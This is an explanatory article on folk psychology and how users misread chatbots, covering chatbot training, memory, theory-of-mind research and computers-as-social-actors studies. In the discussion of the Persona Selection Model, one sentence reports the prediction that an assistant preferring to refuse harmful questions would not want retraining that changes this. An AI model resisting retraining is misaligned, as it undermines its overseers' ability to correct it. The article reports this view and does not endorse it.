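# Folk psychology and user misconceptions about chatbots

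## Folk psychology, chatbots and the claim that links them

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. For example, someone might say that a neighbour took an umbrella because she expected rain. Chatbots are computer systems that hold conversations in ordinary language, which encourages people to explain and predict their behaviour in the same way. Some chatbot researchers worry that this misleads users about the systems' knowledge, honesty and goals.

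The following exchange is invented, but regular chatbot users will have met something like it. A woman asks a chatbot which day a museum is closed, and it answers Monday. She checks the museum's website, finds that it is closed on Tuesday, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot says she is right and apologizes. It says it confused the museum with another one in the same city and will be more careful with opening times from now on.

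If a friend had said all this, she would conclude that:

- he believed the museum closed on Mondays and has now changed his mind;
- he wanted to help her, so the mistake was an honest one;
- he remembers how the mistake came about, and the mix-up with the other museum really happened;
- he knows the city's museums fairly well, or at least well enough to confuse two of them;
- he feels a little sorry;
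- he will remember the correction, and next week he will check before he answers.

These are sensible conclusions to draw about a friend, and they guide what she does next. She will probably take his word about the museum café, and she will not expect to have to correct him again tomorrow.

### Four terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes folk psychology as a way of understanding intentional actions "in mentalistic terms". On a standard account it reports, this requires people at least to attribute an attitude (such as believing or wanting), give it a content (such as that the museum closes on Mondays), and appreciate how attitudes fit together. The last requirement is what allows them to make predictions, because a belief alone does not determine what someone will say. A friend who believes the museum closes on Mondays will say so if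 he wants to help the person asking, but will name another day if he wants to mislead her. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where people get this ability.

A mental state attribution is a single judgment that something has a particular mental state. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) look for such judgments message by message, taking feeling, wanting and judging as typical states, and record who attributes the state to whom. In the museum exchange, the chatbot attributes a state to itself when it replies "I mixed them up", and the woman attributes one to the chatbot when she types "you must have been thinking of the other museum". She could easily read the first sentence without ever thinking the second. An attribution may not be used to explain or predict anything, whereas folk psychology proper joins several attributions together to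 do so.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. These characteristics need not be mental, so a driver who gives her navigation system a name and a gender is anthropomorphising it even if she never supposes that it wants anything. Folk psychology also applies to people, so a man working out what his sister wants for her birthday is using it without anthropomorphising anyone. Some writers use "anthropomorphism" only for mistaken attributions. In that sense, saying that chatbot users anthropomorphise would assume that they are wrong, so this section uses the neutral sense, which leaves open whether the attribution is correct.

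The intentional stance, a term coined by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. The person making the prediction works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player does this when she expects a chess program to protect its queen. Dennett contrasted this method with the design stance, in which predictions are based on what a thing was built to do, and the physical stance, in which they are based on its material make-up and the laws of physics.

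The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "the intentional stance" as another name for folk psychology, but it also explains why the two are worth distinguishing. Folk psychology, taken at face value, has "heavy-duty" commitments because it holds that beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour. Dennett's "light-duty" version treats attributions of beliefs and desires as quick tools for prediction, with no further commitment to what lies inside. The chess player can therefore say that the program wants to win and drop the idea when it stops helping her. Someone who thinks the chatbot is really sorry would have to give up a belief about its inner state. Which of these attitudes chatbot users take is partly an empirical question, and whether chatbots have beliefs at all is a separate dispute.

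### How a chatbot comes to say what it says

Predicting a chatbot from the design stance requires knowing roughly how developers build it. They start with a large language model (LLM), a network with very many adjustable values called parameters. In the first phase, called pre-training, they train it on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, stresses how much this simple task demands. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. The training text also contains many conversations in which someone is corrected, apologizes and offers a reason.

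A pre-trained model can already serve as a crude chatbot. Developers lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next turn. To get a better chatbot, they train the model further, in a phase called post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods. The model may learn from curated example conversations. It may also learn from human ratings, usually through a second model, called a reward model, that learns from people's judgments how to score replies. Training can then push the chatbot towards replies that score well. Or developers may train it against a written description of how it should behave, with a model instead of a person doing much of the rating. Lu and colleagues describe the result as "a model adept at predicting what this Assistant character might say".

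That character is the chatbot's persona, and developers shape it deliberately. *Open Character Training* (2025) uses "character training" for the part of post-training that makes the assistant more engaging and gives it traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness. It notes that the leading companies do not publish the full details, though they do publish descriptions of the character they are aiming for. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. They deliberately use words like "virtue" and "wisdom", partly because they expect a model trained on human text to draw on human concepts anyway. What looks human in a chatbot therefore comes partly from design and partly from the training text.

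Neither kind of document is a reliable guide to what a given chatbot will do. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match their description. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a comparable document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why its models fall short of it. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and no training covers every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes.

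The operator is the company or developer that deploys the chatbot and sets its instructions. It may be the company that trained the model or, for example, a bank that has built a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The operator's instructions are usually in a system prompt, a text that precedes the conversation and that the user normally does not see. When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants its models to put OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions and then the user's, although the rules let developers and users change many defaults, such as tone.

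Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) instructs the model to use a warm tone and avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly". It gives the end of June 2026 as the date after which the model's knowledge is unreliable, and tells the model to suggest a web search where its information may be out of date. It also says Claude should own its mistakes and work to fix them, with "accountability without self-abasement, excessive apology, self-critique, or surrender". If Claude's apologies give a user the impression of a composed and self-respecting personality, that impression is partly an effect of this instruction.

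According to the same prompt, users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier replies may have come from a different model. A switch can also happen without the user choosing it. Anthropic's prompt of 30 October 2026 for another model, Claude Opus 5, mentions a safety mechanism that sometimes sends Opus 5 questions that users meant for Claude Fable 5 or 5.1. After such a switch, the model that apologises for "Monday" may not be the one that wrote it.

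Memory is perhaps the part of a chatbot that users are most likely to misjudge by analogy with people, because it depends on product settings. Within one conversation, the system feeds the earlier turns back into the model for each reply. A conversation does not by itself change the model's parameters, so anything carried over to the next one must be stored as text. According to OpenAI, the first version of ChatGPT's memory wrote short notes during a chat in response to strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes tended to become outdated. In April 2025 the company added a background process that also draws on past chats. Users can switch off either kind of memory, and OpenAI cautions in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats.

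According to Anthropic, Claude's memory consists of individual topics that the system saves as the user chats. Memory is on by default for members of most organisations that joined on or after 31 October 2026. In organisations that joined earlier, it is off until the member turns it on. Claude can therefore tell users at two different firms that it will remember something when only one of them has memory switched on.

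On this account, the word "Monday" in the museum exchange was the model's continuation of a dialogue, perhaps based on old or muddled text about museums and perhaps produced without a web search. The apology was also a continuation, with wording shaped partly by human habits in the training text, by post-training and possibly by a line in a system prompt. The model generated the story about the other museum in the same way as the error, and the story may or may not describe what produced that error. The promise could at most lead to a note being saved for later conversations. Such a note could supply this museum's closing day, but it would not retrain the model to be careful about museums in general.

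### The claim and what would break it

The claim that folk psychology makes users misread chatbots is really a sequence of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Conversation sets off folk psychology. A system that answers in fluent, responsive sentences triggers the habits that people use on one another.
2. Users attribute beliefs and goals to the chatbot.
3. They form predictions from these attributions, for example that it will remember a correction because it was sorry.
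4. The predictions fail in a consistent direction, towards what would have been true of a person.

Applying human patterns to chatbots can lead users to underestimate them as well as overestimate them. A woman who decides that a chatbot must be hopeless at mathematics because it got a museum's closing day wrong is using a human pattern, and she expects too little of the chatbot as a result.

The first part of the claim is that conversation triggers folk psychology. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article by psychologists for general readers, supports this idea, saying that people can use the same mental channel for chatbots that they use for conversations with humans. But it also describes a "Theory of Machine", meaning people's beliefs about how intelligent systems work, what information they use and what they can do. These beliefs might come more from experience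 with other software than from experience with people. A fair test would give users the same information once as a conversation and once as a plain list of search results. If users attributed beliefs and goals to the system equally often in both cases, or hardly ever in either, conversation would not be the trigger.

People often say that a chatbot "thinks" or "wants" something, but this does not by itself show that they attribute beliefs and goals to it, since they also say that a car does not want to start. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) raises the same problem for consciousness, asking whether people who call a chatbot conscious believe it or are only endorsing a form of words. Only genuine belief would suggest that they overestimate the system. Questionnaires are poorly suited to settling the question for beliefs and goals, because a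 person who has never considered whether a chatbot wants anything will still tick a box when asked. Evidence that users drop such talk as soon as something depends on it, or that the talk makes no difference to what else they believe about the system, would undermine the claim that they attribute beliefs and goals to it.

Even if the attributions are sincere, they might not affect people's predictions. The woman may expect the next answer about museums to be right because the last ten were, or because she thinks of computers as accurate, and her sense that the chatbot is sorry may have nothing to do with it. A correlation between attributing more mind and trusting more would not settle the matter, since a third factor, such as enthusiasm for technology, could produce both. An experiment could settle it by changing the attribution while keeping the chatbot's record of right and wrong answers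 the same. If the predictions did not change, the attribution would not be influencing them.

If the explanation fails at any of these points, the errors remain but need another cause. The claim that predictions fail in a consistent direction is different, because without it there is no pattern of errors to explain. It would be false if users expected too much likeness to a person about as often as too little. It would also be false if their predictions usually succeeded, and here the claim has serious opponents. Marks and colleagues argue that it is productive to reason about the Assistant as one would about a person. They compare the LLM to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story, and argue that it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the LLM but is sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. For instance, someone who knows that Claude prefers not to answer harmful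 questions can predict that it will also not want retraining that would make it answer them.

The argument is persuasive, but it covers less than it may seem to. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they acknowledge that a human-like character can make very unhuman mistakes when the underlying model lacks an ability, as when a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word. Their examples also mostly concern the character's traits and preferences. Whether the chatbot will remember the woman's correction, as she expects, depends on the product around the character, and understanding the Assistant's personality won't tell her whether her employer has switched memory on.

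Researchers who test her predictions also have to report which system they used and when. "It will remember what I told it" was a poor prediction about most chatbots a few years ago. It is now often a good one for a user with the right settings, even if her way of thinking has not changed.

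## How people infer goals and beliefs from behaviour

The woman in the museum exchange concluded from a few sentences that the chatbot wanted to help her. People draw conclusions like this about one another all day, and psychologists were studying how they do it long before chatbots existed. In many of the classic experiments, which use very little language, researchers show adults or infants something that moves and record how they interpret it. Psychologists often call the ability to infer goals and beliefs from behaviour "theory of mind", a term from a 1978 study of chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. Its meaning largely overlaps with that of "folk psychology".

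### A film of moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes, made with cardboard shapes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

A first group of 34 women wrote down what happened in the film, with no other instructions. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people, although two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

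A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. Thirty-five used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. Half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman. Near the end, the large triangle breaks the walls of the house, and 34 students said it did so out of anger or frustration that the other two had escaped. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories differed much more from one another.

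Heider and Simmel traced the interpretations that viewers shared to particular movements. The small triangle and the disc seem to belong together because they enter and leave together. The large triangle seems to win the fight because it hits more often and drives the small triangle back.

The film shows how little people need in order to see goals and feelings, but the shapes did not move at random. Heider and Simmel had staged a fight and a chase, and used those words in their own list of scenes, so the students were partly recovering a story already in the film. A student who wrote that a triangle was "blinded by rage" also didn't have to believe that cardboard feels anything. Still, the impression seems hard to suppress. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) cites a later study in which similar shapes gave adults an impression of mental states even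 when the researchers had told them not to interpret the shapes that way.

### What infants expect of a hand or a ball

Infants cannot describe what they saw, so researchers measure how long they look. They repeat an event until the infant loses interest, and then change something. If the infant looks longer at one change than at another, they take this as a sign that the infant expected that change less. Infants also look longer at things that are merely new, so a good experiment has to separate the effect of novelty from that of a violated expectation.

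*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward in which infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the hand either made the same movement, which now ended at the other toy, or made a new movement to reach the old one. The infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, even though the movement was familiar. Woodward found this effect at nine and six months, and a weaker one at five months. The effect disappeared when an object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead of a hand. Other laboratories have repeated the main finding many times.

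Csibra objects that the result shows only that infants connect a hand with a toy, which they might do without understanding that the hand moved in order to get it. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) comes closer to showing that understanding. Infants watched an animation in which a ball jumped over a barrier to reach another ball. Once they had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier and showed two new films. In one, the ball made the same jump, and in the other it went straight to the second ball. Infants who were only tracking movements should have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new. Twelve-month-olds instead looked longer at the jump, which no longer had any purpose. A follow-up experiment found the same at nine months. Infants did not show this pattern in a control version where the barrier had stood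 behind the ball from the start, so that the jump never served a purpose.

Infants can also work out a goal that they have never seen an agent achieve. Csibra describes an animation in which a large ball chases a small one off the screen without catching it. The researchers then showed twelve-month-olds what happened next. The small ball stopped, and the infants looked longer if the large ball went past than if it stopped beside the small one.

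The 1995 paper concluded that one-year-olds take Dennett's intentional stance towards the ball. Csibra, one of its authors, later argued that they take a more modest "teleological stance". An infant taking this stance expects the movement to be an efficient way of reaching the end state in the physical surroundings. The infant does not need to think that the ball wants to get there or believes that there is a barrier in the way. If Csibra is right, attributing a goal to something requires much less than attributing a mind to it.

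The evidence is less consistent when researchers measure where children look before an action is complete. In one experiment, 11-month-olds looked ahead to the toy that a hand had grasped before, even though the toy was now in a new place. But Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports that later studies failed to replicate this, and that children aged one to three more often expected the hand to repeat its old path. *Adults, but not preschoolers or toddlers integrate situational constraints in their action anticipations* reports that only adults took the constraints of the situation into account when anticipating an action. Young children's sense of efficiency therefore shows more clearly in how they react to an event than in how they predict one.

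### Working backwards from an action to a goal

The students watching the film and the infants watching the ball seem to assume something similar, namely that an agent will usually take a fairly direct way to its goal. Baker and colleagues turned this assumption into a mathematical model. Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An observer who sees the actions has to go in the other direction, and the researchers call this inverse planning. Their model uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence:

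P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal. The second term, the prior, is how probable the goal was before the agent did anything. The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each possible goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

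Suppose a woman sees her neighbour leave his house on a Saturday morning. She knows that he goes to the bakery on eight Saturdays out of ten and to the library on the other two. The bakery is to the left and the library to the right. He turns right, though he could still reach the bakery by going round the block.

Most people take the short route, so the woman reckons that her neighbour would turn right 90% of the time if he were going to the library, but only 10% of the time if he were going to the bakery. She multiplies each figure by the probability she gave that destination before he turned, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the library and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the bakery. Dividing 0.18 by the total of 0.26 gives about 0.69, so seeing him turn right raises the probability that he is going to the library from 20% to about 69%.

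But suppose the neighbour has a new dog and likes to take it the long way round. He now turns right on 70% of his trips to the bakery and 30% of his trips to the library. The same calculation gives the library a probability of about 10%.

| How the neighbour walks | Turns right if going to the bakery | Turns right if going to the library | Probability of the library after he turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
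| Usually the short way | 10% | 90% | 69% |
| Either way, at random | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Usually the long way | 70% | 30% | 10% |

If the woman has not heard about the dog, she will think the library is more likely than not when it is unlikely. Her arithmetic and her knowledge of his Saturdays are correct. Her only mistake is about how he gets to places, and she cannot detect it from the calculation. People run the same risk when they apply what they know of human behaviour to another kind of agent, for example when they take a chatbot's apology as a sign of regret.

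The mistake also affects what she expects him to do next. To predict an action, an observer in the model averages its probability under each goal, giving more weight to the more probable goals. Suppose that at the next corner the neighbour can go straight on to the library or turn back towards the bakery. If the woman expects him to go straight on 90% of the time for the library and 10% of the time for the bakery, she should put the chance of his going straight on at about 65% (0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1).

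Baker and colleagues calculate the likelihoods by giving each step a penalty, so that an agent tends to choose the route with the smaller total penalty. A number called β sets how consistently it does so. When β is zero the agent moves at random, as in the second row of the table, and when β is high it almost always takes the best route. The dog walker needs a different change to the model, because for him a longer route is not a penalty.

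To test the model, 16 people were shown a film of a dot moving across a grid with three lettered places and a wall in the way. When the film paused, they rated how likely each place was to be the dot's goal. Sometimes the wall had a gap. If the dot went round the wall anyway, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the place it could have reached directly through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path did not lower their ratings for that place.

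The best version of the model assumed that an agent keeps its goal most of the time but occasionally changes it. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A much cruder rule, that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards, reached 0.96. Better evidence for inverse planning comes from a small set of cases in which the dot's latest steps fitted two places equally well but its whole path favoured one of them. People rated the favoured place almost twice as likely as the other, whereas the crude rule predicted about equal ratings. In a second experiment, participants saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The gap was a little wider there, with correlations of 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the crude rule.

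In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that scientists were unsure how the dots, introduced as intelligent aliens, decided where to go. The model fitted this group best with a lower β, so the participants seem to have treated the aliens as less predictable. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instruction may be the reason, although the task was also harder. People may therefore adjust their likelihoods when someone warns them that an agent is unfamiliar.

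Neither experiment shows when people see something as an agent, because the story about aliens had already established that. The model also assumes that the agent can see the whole maze, so the agent's beliefs are always true. Later models drop this assumption. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse planning models can closely match how people infer beliefs, preferences and other things from behaviour.

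The formula doesn't specify where observers get their likelihoods. *What Are They Up To?* contrasts two answers. On the simulation account, people use their own planning system to work out what would have led them to act as the other person did. On the "theory theory" account, they rely on general knowledge of how people behave. The woman could ask herself which way she would walk to the bakery, or remember which way most people go. Either method will mislead her about an agent that works differently from her and from everyone she has met.

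### The false-belief test

Someone who looks for her keys in the wrong drawer is acting sensibly if she believes they are there. To predict where she will look, an observer has to keep track of her belief as well as her goal. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested whether children can do this. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes away. His mother moves it to another cupboard while he is out, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. A child who considers only Maxi's goal will point to the cupboard where the chocolate is now.

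Wimmer and Perner told each child two stories of this kind. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified the test by using two dolls, Sally and Anne, and their version became the standard one.

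Bloom and German (2000) explain why Maxi's belief has to be false. If he were right about the chocolate, a child could predict where he would search just by knowing where the chocolate is. When he is wrong, the child's prediction shows whether they understand that people act on what they believe, even if it isn't true. Bloom and German also point out that the test is hard for other reasons, such as having to follow what two characters do, so a child who fails may still understand that beliefs can be false.

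Spoken versions of the test give consistent results. *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies. According to Zimmer's summary, fewer than 20% of children pass at two and a half, and about half pass roughly a year later. Wellman and colleagues argued that children's understanding of belief really changes in these years. If younger children failed only because the task was badly designed, simpler versions should have removed the difference between ages, and they did not.

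Adults, like young children, can wrongly assume that other people share their beliefs. Wang and Leslie (2016), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, tracked eye movements and found this bias in both preschoolers and adults. They describe it as a sensible prior. A woman's neighbour, for example, shares most of her beliefs about their street, so it makes sense for her to assume they agree until she has a reason not to.

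### Do toddlers track beliefs?

Two influential studies seemed to show that children understand false beliefs long before they can answer questions about Maxi. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who hid a toy and did not see it move somewhere else. The infants spent less time looking when she searched where she had left the toy than when she searched where it really was, according to *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*. Onishi and Baillargeon took this to mean that the infants expected her to act on her false belief.

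Victoria Southgate and colleagues followed in 2007 with a test of where children look before someone acts. Two-year-olds watched a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes and then take it away while an actor's back was turned. When she turned round again, most of the children looked towards the window she would reach through if she acted on her false belief. The study included only 20 children.

Other researchers have had great difficulty repeating these results. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tested 18-month-olds, whose looking times suggested no clear prediction about what an agent with a false belief would do. Hernik, Kampis and colleagues (2022), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers with the original films and procedure, and two of the original authors took part. Zimmer counts this and several others as failed replications.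 She also cites a review of published and unpublished studies in which failures and partial successes together outnumber full successes. A meta-analysis she cites found signs of publication bias, with small studies and large effects more likely to be published.

The original results could also have other explanations. Toddlers may have learned a rule of behaviour, for example that people look for things where they last saw them. Or, as the psychologist Cecilia Heyes has suggested, they may be reacting to new colours, shapes and movements in the test scene. Defenders of the early findings replied that many of the failed replications had methodological problems. On the other side, *Do infants understand false beliefs?* called the question open and said that only a large joint study could settle it.

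ManyBabies 2 was such a study, run by many laboratories and co-authored by Baillargeon. It first tested something simpler than false belief, namely whether people look ahead differently when an agent knows where something is and when she does not. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), the 703 adults clearly distinguished the two cases, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not do so in the way the researchers had predicted. Toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to an agent's goal, so the method could at least detect that kind of anticipation.

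Toddlers may still be able to tell knowledge from ignorance despite this result. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or only failed to show it in their eye movements. Using a different task, Powell and colleagues fully replicated an earlier finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to what others do not know. But Schuwerk and colleagues' result seriously weakens the claim that toddlers track false beliefs, a more demanding ability. The evidence that infants infer goals is much stronger.

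### Innate, built or taught

Those who think folk psychology is innate hold that infants are born with mental mechanisms specifically for dealing with agents. Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge proposes a few innate systems, including one for objects, one for number, and one for agents and their goals. Alan Leslie proposed a dedicated mechanism for representing beliefs and similar states. On his view, young children have the concept of belief but cannot yet set aside the assumption that a belief is true. Wang and Leslie's finding that adults share this bias fits that view well. In *The Blank Slate*, Steven Pinker lists intuitive psychology, along with intuitive physics and others, among the human mind's evolved faculties.

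Simon Baron-Cohen's argument draws on evidence from autism. In the 1985 study, 80% of the autistic children failed the Sally and Anne test, whereas most of the children with Down's syndrome passed, although their general mental ability was lower. This suggested that a specialised system can be impaired while general intelligence is not. But later researchers found that deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign fluently are also late to pass such tests, because they lack years of easy conversation and not because they have such an impairment.

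The other main argument for innateness is that infants can interpret actions very early. Liu and Spelke (2016) found that six-month-olds already expect agents to avoid unnecessary effort. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo et al., 2023) showed that infants can work out the goal of a reach before they can reach for things themselves, so they cannot have learned this from their own reaching. Csibra adds that infants attribute goals to balls as readily as to people, which would be surprising if they had to learn about goals from long experience of human behaviour. These findings make some innate basis for reading goals plausible, but they don't prove it, since a six-month-old has watched people act for half a year. They also provide little evidence about how infants come to understand beliefs. Liu and Spelke treat the origins of the fuller ability, which includes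 attributing beliefs and desires, as an open question.

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argue that children build their understanding of minds much as scientists build theories. Children begin with some ideas about people, use them to make predictions, and revise them when some predictions fail. This explains why understanding seems to come in a certain order. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, describes a gradual progression from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs. Gopnik and Wellman's account also fits a mistake that young children make about themselves. When three-year-olds find pencils in a sweet box, many say they had thought all along that it held pencils. If they could simply observe their own beliefs and use them as a model for other people's, they should not make this mistake.

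The two views are closer than they look, because Gopnik and Wellman accept that infants have a starting point. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) proposes a middle position in which infants first recognise goals without any idea of minds, and children later extend this to explain actions by beliefs and desires. The replication failures make this position more attractive than it was in 2007, when toddlers seemed to have both abilities.

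Heyes and the neuroscientist Chris Frith give culture a larger part. In a 2014 article they compared reading minds to reading print. Children are born with abilities that help them learn to read, but other people teach them the alphabet. In the same way, adults teach children to think about minds by talking about what people think and want. Zimmer reports that a child's use of words for mental states at two and a half predicts how well the child understands minds at four. She also cites stronger evidence from an experiment in which training in such words improved children's understanding of knowledge and ignorance before the age of three. This shows that ordinary talk could be one cause of the ability, though the ability may still have an innate basis.

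Comparisons between cultures show both similarities and differences in how children come to understand that beliefs can be false. In 2005, Tara Callaghan and colleagues tested children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand, and found that most children in each country could pass a false-belief test by about age five. But a 2008 meta-analysis of studies in China and North America found that the typical age differed between places by two years or more, although children everywhere improved in a similar way. A larger study in Samoa found that most children did not pass until about age eight.

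The order in which children learn to understand other minds can differ between cultures, as can the timing. Australian preschoolers tend to grasp that two people can hold different opinions before they grasp that someone who has not seen something will not know about it. Iranian and Chinese preschoolers tend to learn these in the opposite order. One proposed explanation is that Iranian and Chinese families talk more about knowledge and less about differences of opinion.

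When children pass a test of belief attribution at a late age, the test may be part of the reason. In some Pacific societies, people consider it improper, or even impossible, to say what is in someone else's mind, and a child brought up this way may be reluctant to say what a character in the test thinks. But the custom is itself a difference in folk psychology. Even if all children can learn to attribute beliefs, adults in different places use the ability differently.

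### How far experience might correct the habit

A learned habit can mislead people as badly as an innate one. A Londoner who has learned to look right before crossing a street may be hit by a car in Paris, where the nearest traffic comes from the left. Folk psychology could likewise be learned and still lead people to misread chatbots, so evidence of such misreadings would not show that it is innate.

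The accounts may differ on how much experience with chatbots would help. If people see goals much as they see shapes, the impression could persist even when they know better. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer, even to someone who has measured both. People can still learn not to act on an impression like that. On Gopnik and Wellman's account, people revise a theory when its predictions fail, so regular users should gradually form a separate theory for chatbots. If Heyes and Frith are right, much depends on what people tell one another, and children who hear adults explain chatbots well may grow up with better habits than their parents.

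However, none of these accounts makes a firm prediction. Even if the tendency to look for goals is innate, people can learn how a particular agent pursues them, as the woman will once she has met the dog. And people who have learned a theory can keep it by explaining away its failures. On any of these accounts, experience corrects a mistake only if people discover it. If the neighbour comes home with bread and no books, the woman learns that she was wrong about the library. But she has no comparable way to check whether a chatbot that apologised was sorry, so she could use it for years without finding out.

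## What makes people treat a chatbot as having a mind

Heider and Simmel's students saw anger in the movements of a cardboard triangle. Chatbots usually prompt such reactions through words alone, and the first chatbot did so with surprisingly few. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in each message and followed a rule for the keyword it found. If a user typed that her sister never listened to her, ELIZA might pick out "sister" and ask about her family, or change "my" to "your" and return the sentence as a question. If it found no keyword, it replied with a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can answer almost anything with a question without seeming ignorant.

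According to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026), many users became emotionally involved with ELIZA and shared intimate thoughts with it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* quotes a 1976 book in which Weizenbaum called this "powerful delusional thinking". His best-known example was his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months but still asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it. Her request doesn't show that she thought ELIZA had a mind, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them.

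### Politeness to a desktop computer

Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested under controlled conditions whether people behave socially towards computers. They concluded that computers are "social actors", meaning that people apply the same social rules to computers as to one another. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes one of their most influential experiments, published in 1994. It relies on the common courtesy of judging someone's work more kindly when that person is the one asking.

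A computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture and then gave them a 12-question test. It told all of them that they had got the same eight questions right, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. Those who stayed gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.5 from those who moved. They seemed to be sparing the computer's feelings, although it had no face or voice and called itself only "this computer". They also used computers every day, so they knew what kind of thing it was.

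Other experiments had similar results. *Talking body*, a later study of computer characters, lists findings that people liked computers that flattered them and rated a computer more highly when the researchers called it a teammate. According to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, putting the person and the computer on the same "blue team" was enough.

Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves explained these results by evolution. For most of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain developed quick, automatic reactions to social behaviour and has had no time to develop different ones for machines. They thought everyone reacted this way, regardless of experience with computers. They also distinguished these reactions from anthropomorphism, by which they meant a conscious belief that the machine is like a person, since a student could be polite to the computer without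 holding that belief.

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022, following the original script with 132 participants. The average rating was 5.7 in both groups. She argues that any social behaviour from a computer was very new to the original students, who mostly used computers for e-mail and word processing, whereas her participants had grown up with machines that talk. If she is right, people may stop treating chatbots as social actors within a generation.

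The result is strong evidence against the claim that everyone reacts this way regardless of experience, but weaker evidence that novelty plays a role. The original experiment had only ten students in each group, so the effect may have been small or absent even in 1994. Heyselaar did not test a newer technology for comparison and relied on a pattern in other studies. She counts a voice-operated navigation system in 2005 as new enough to produce the effect, but not a text chatbot in 2003, a distinction that seems to depend on knowing the results. She also acknowledges that her participants may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared data over the internet.

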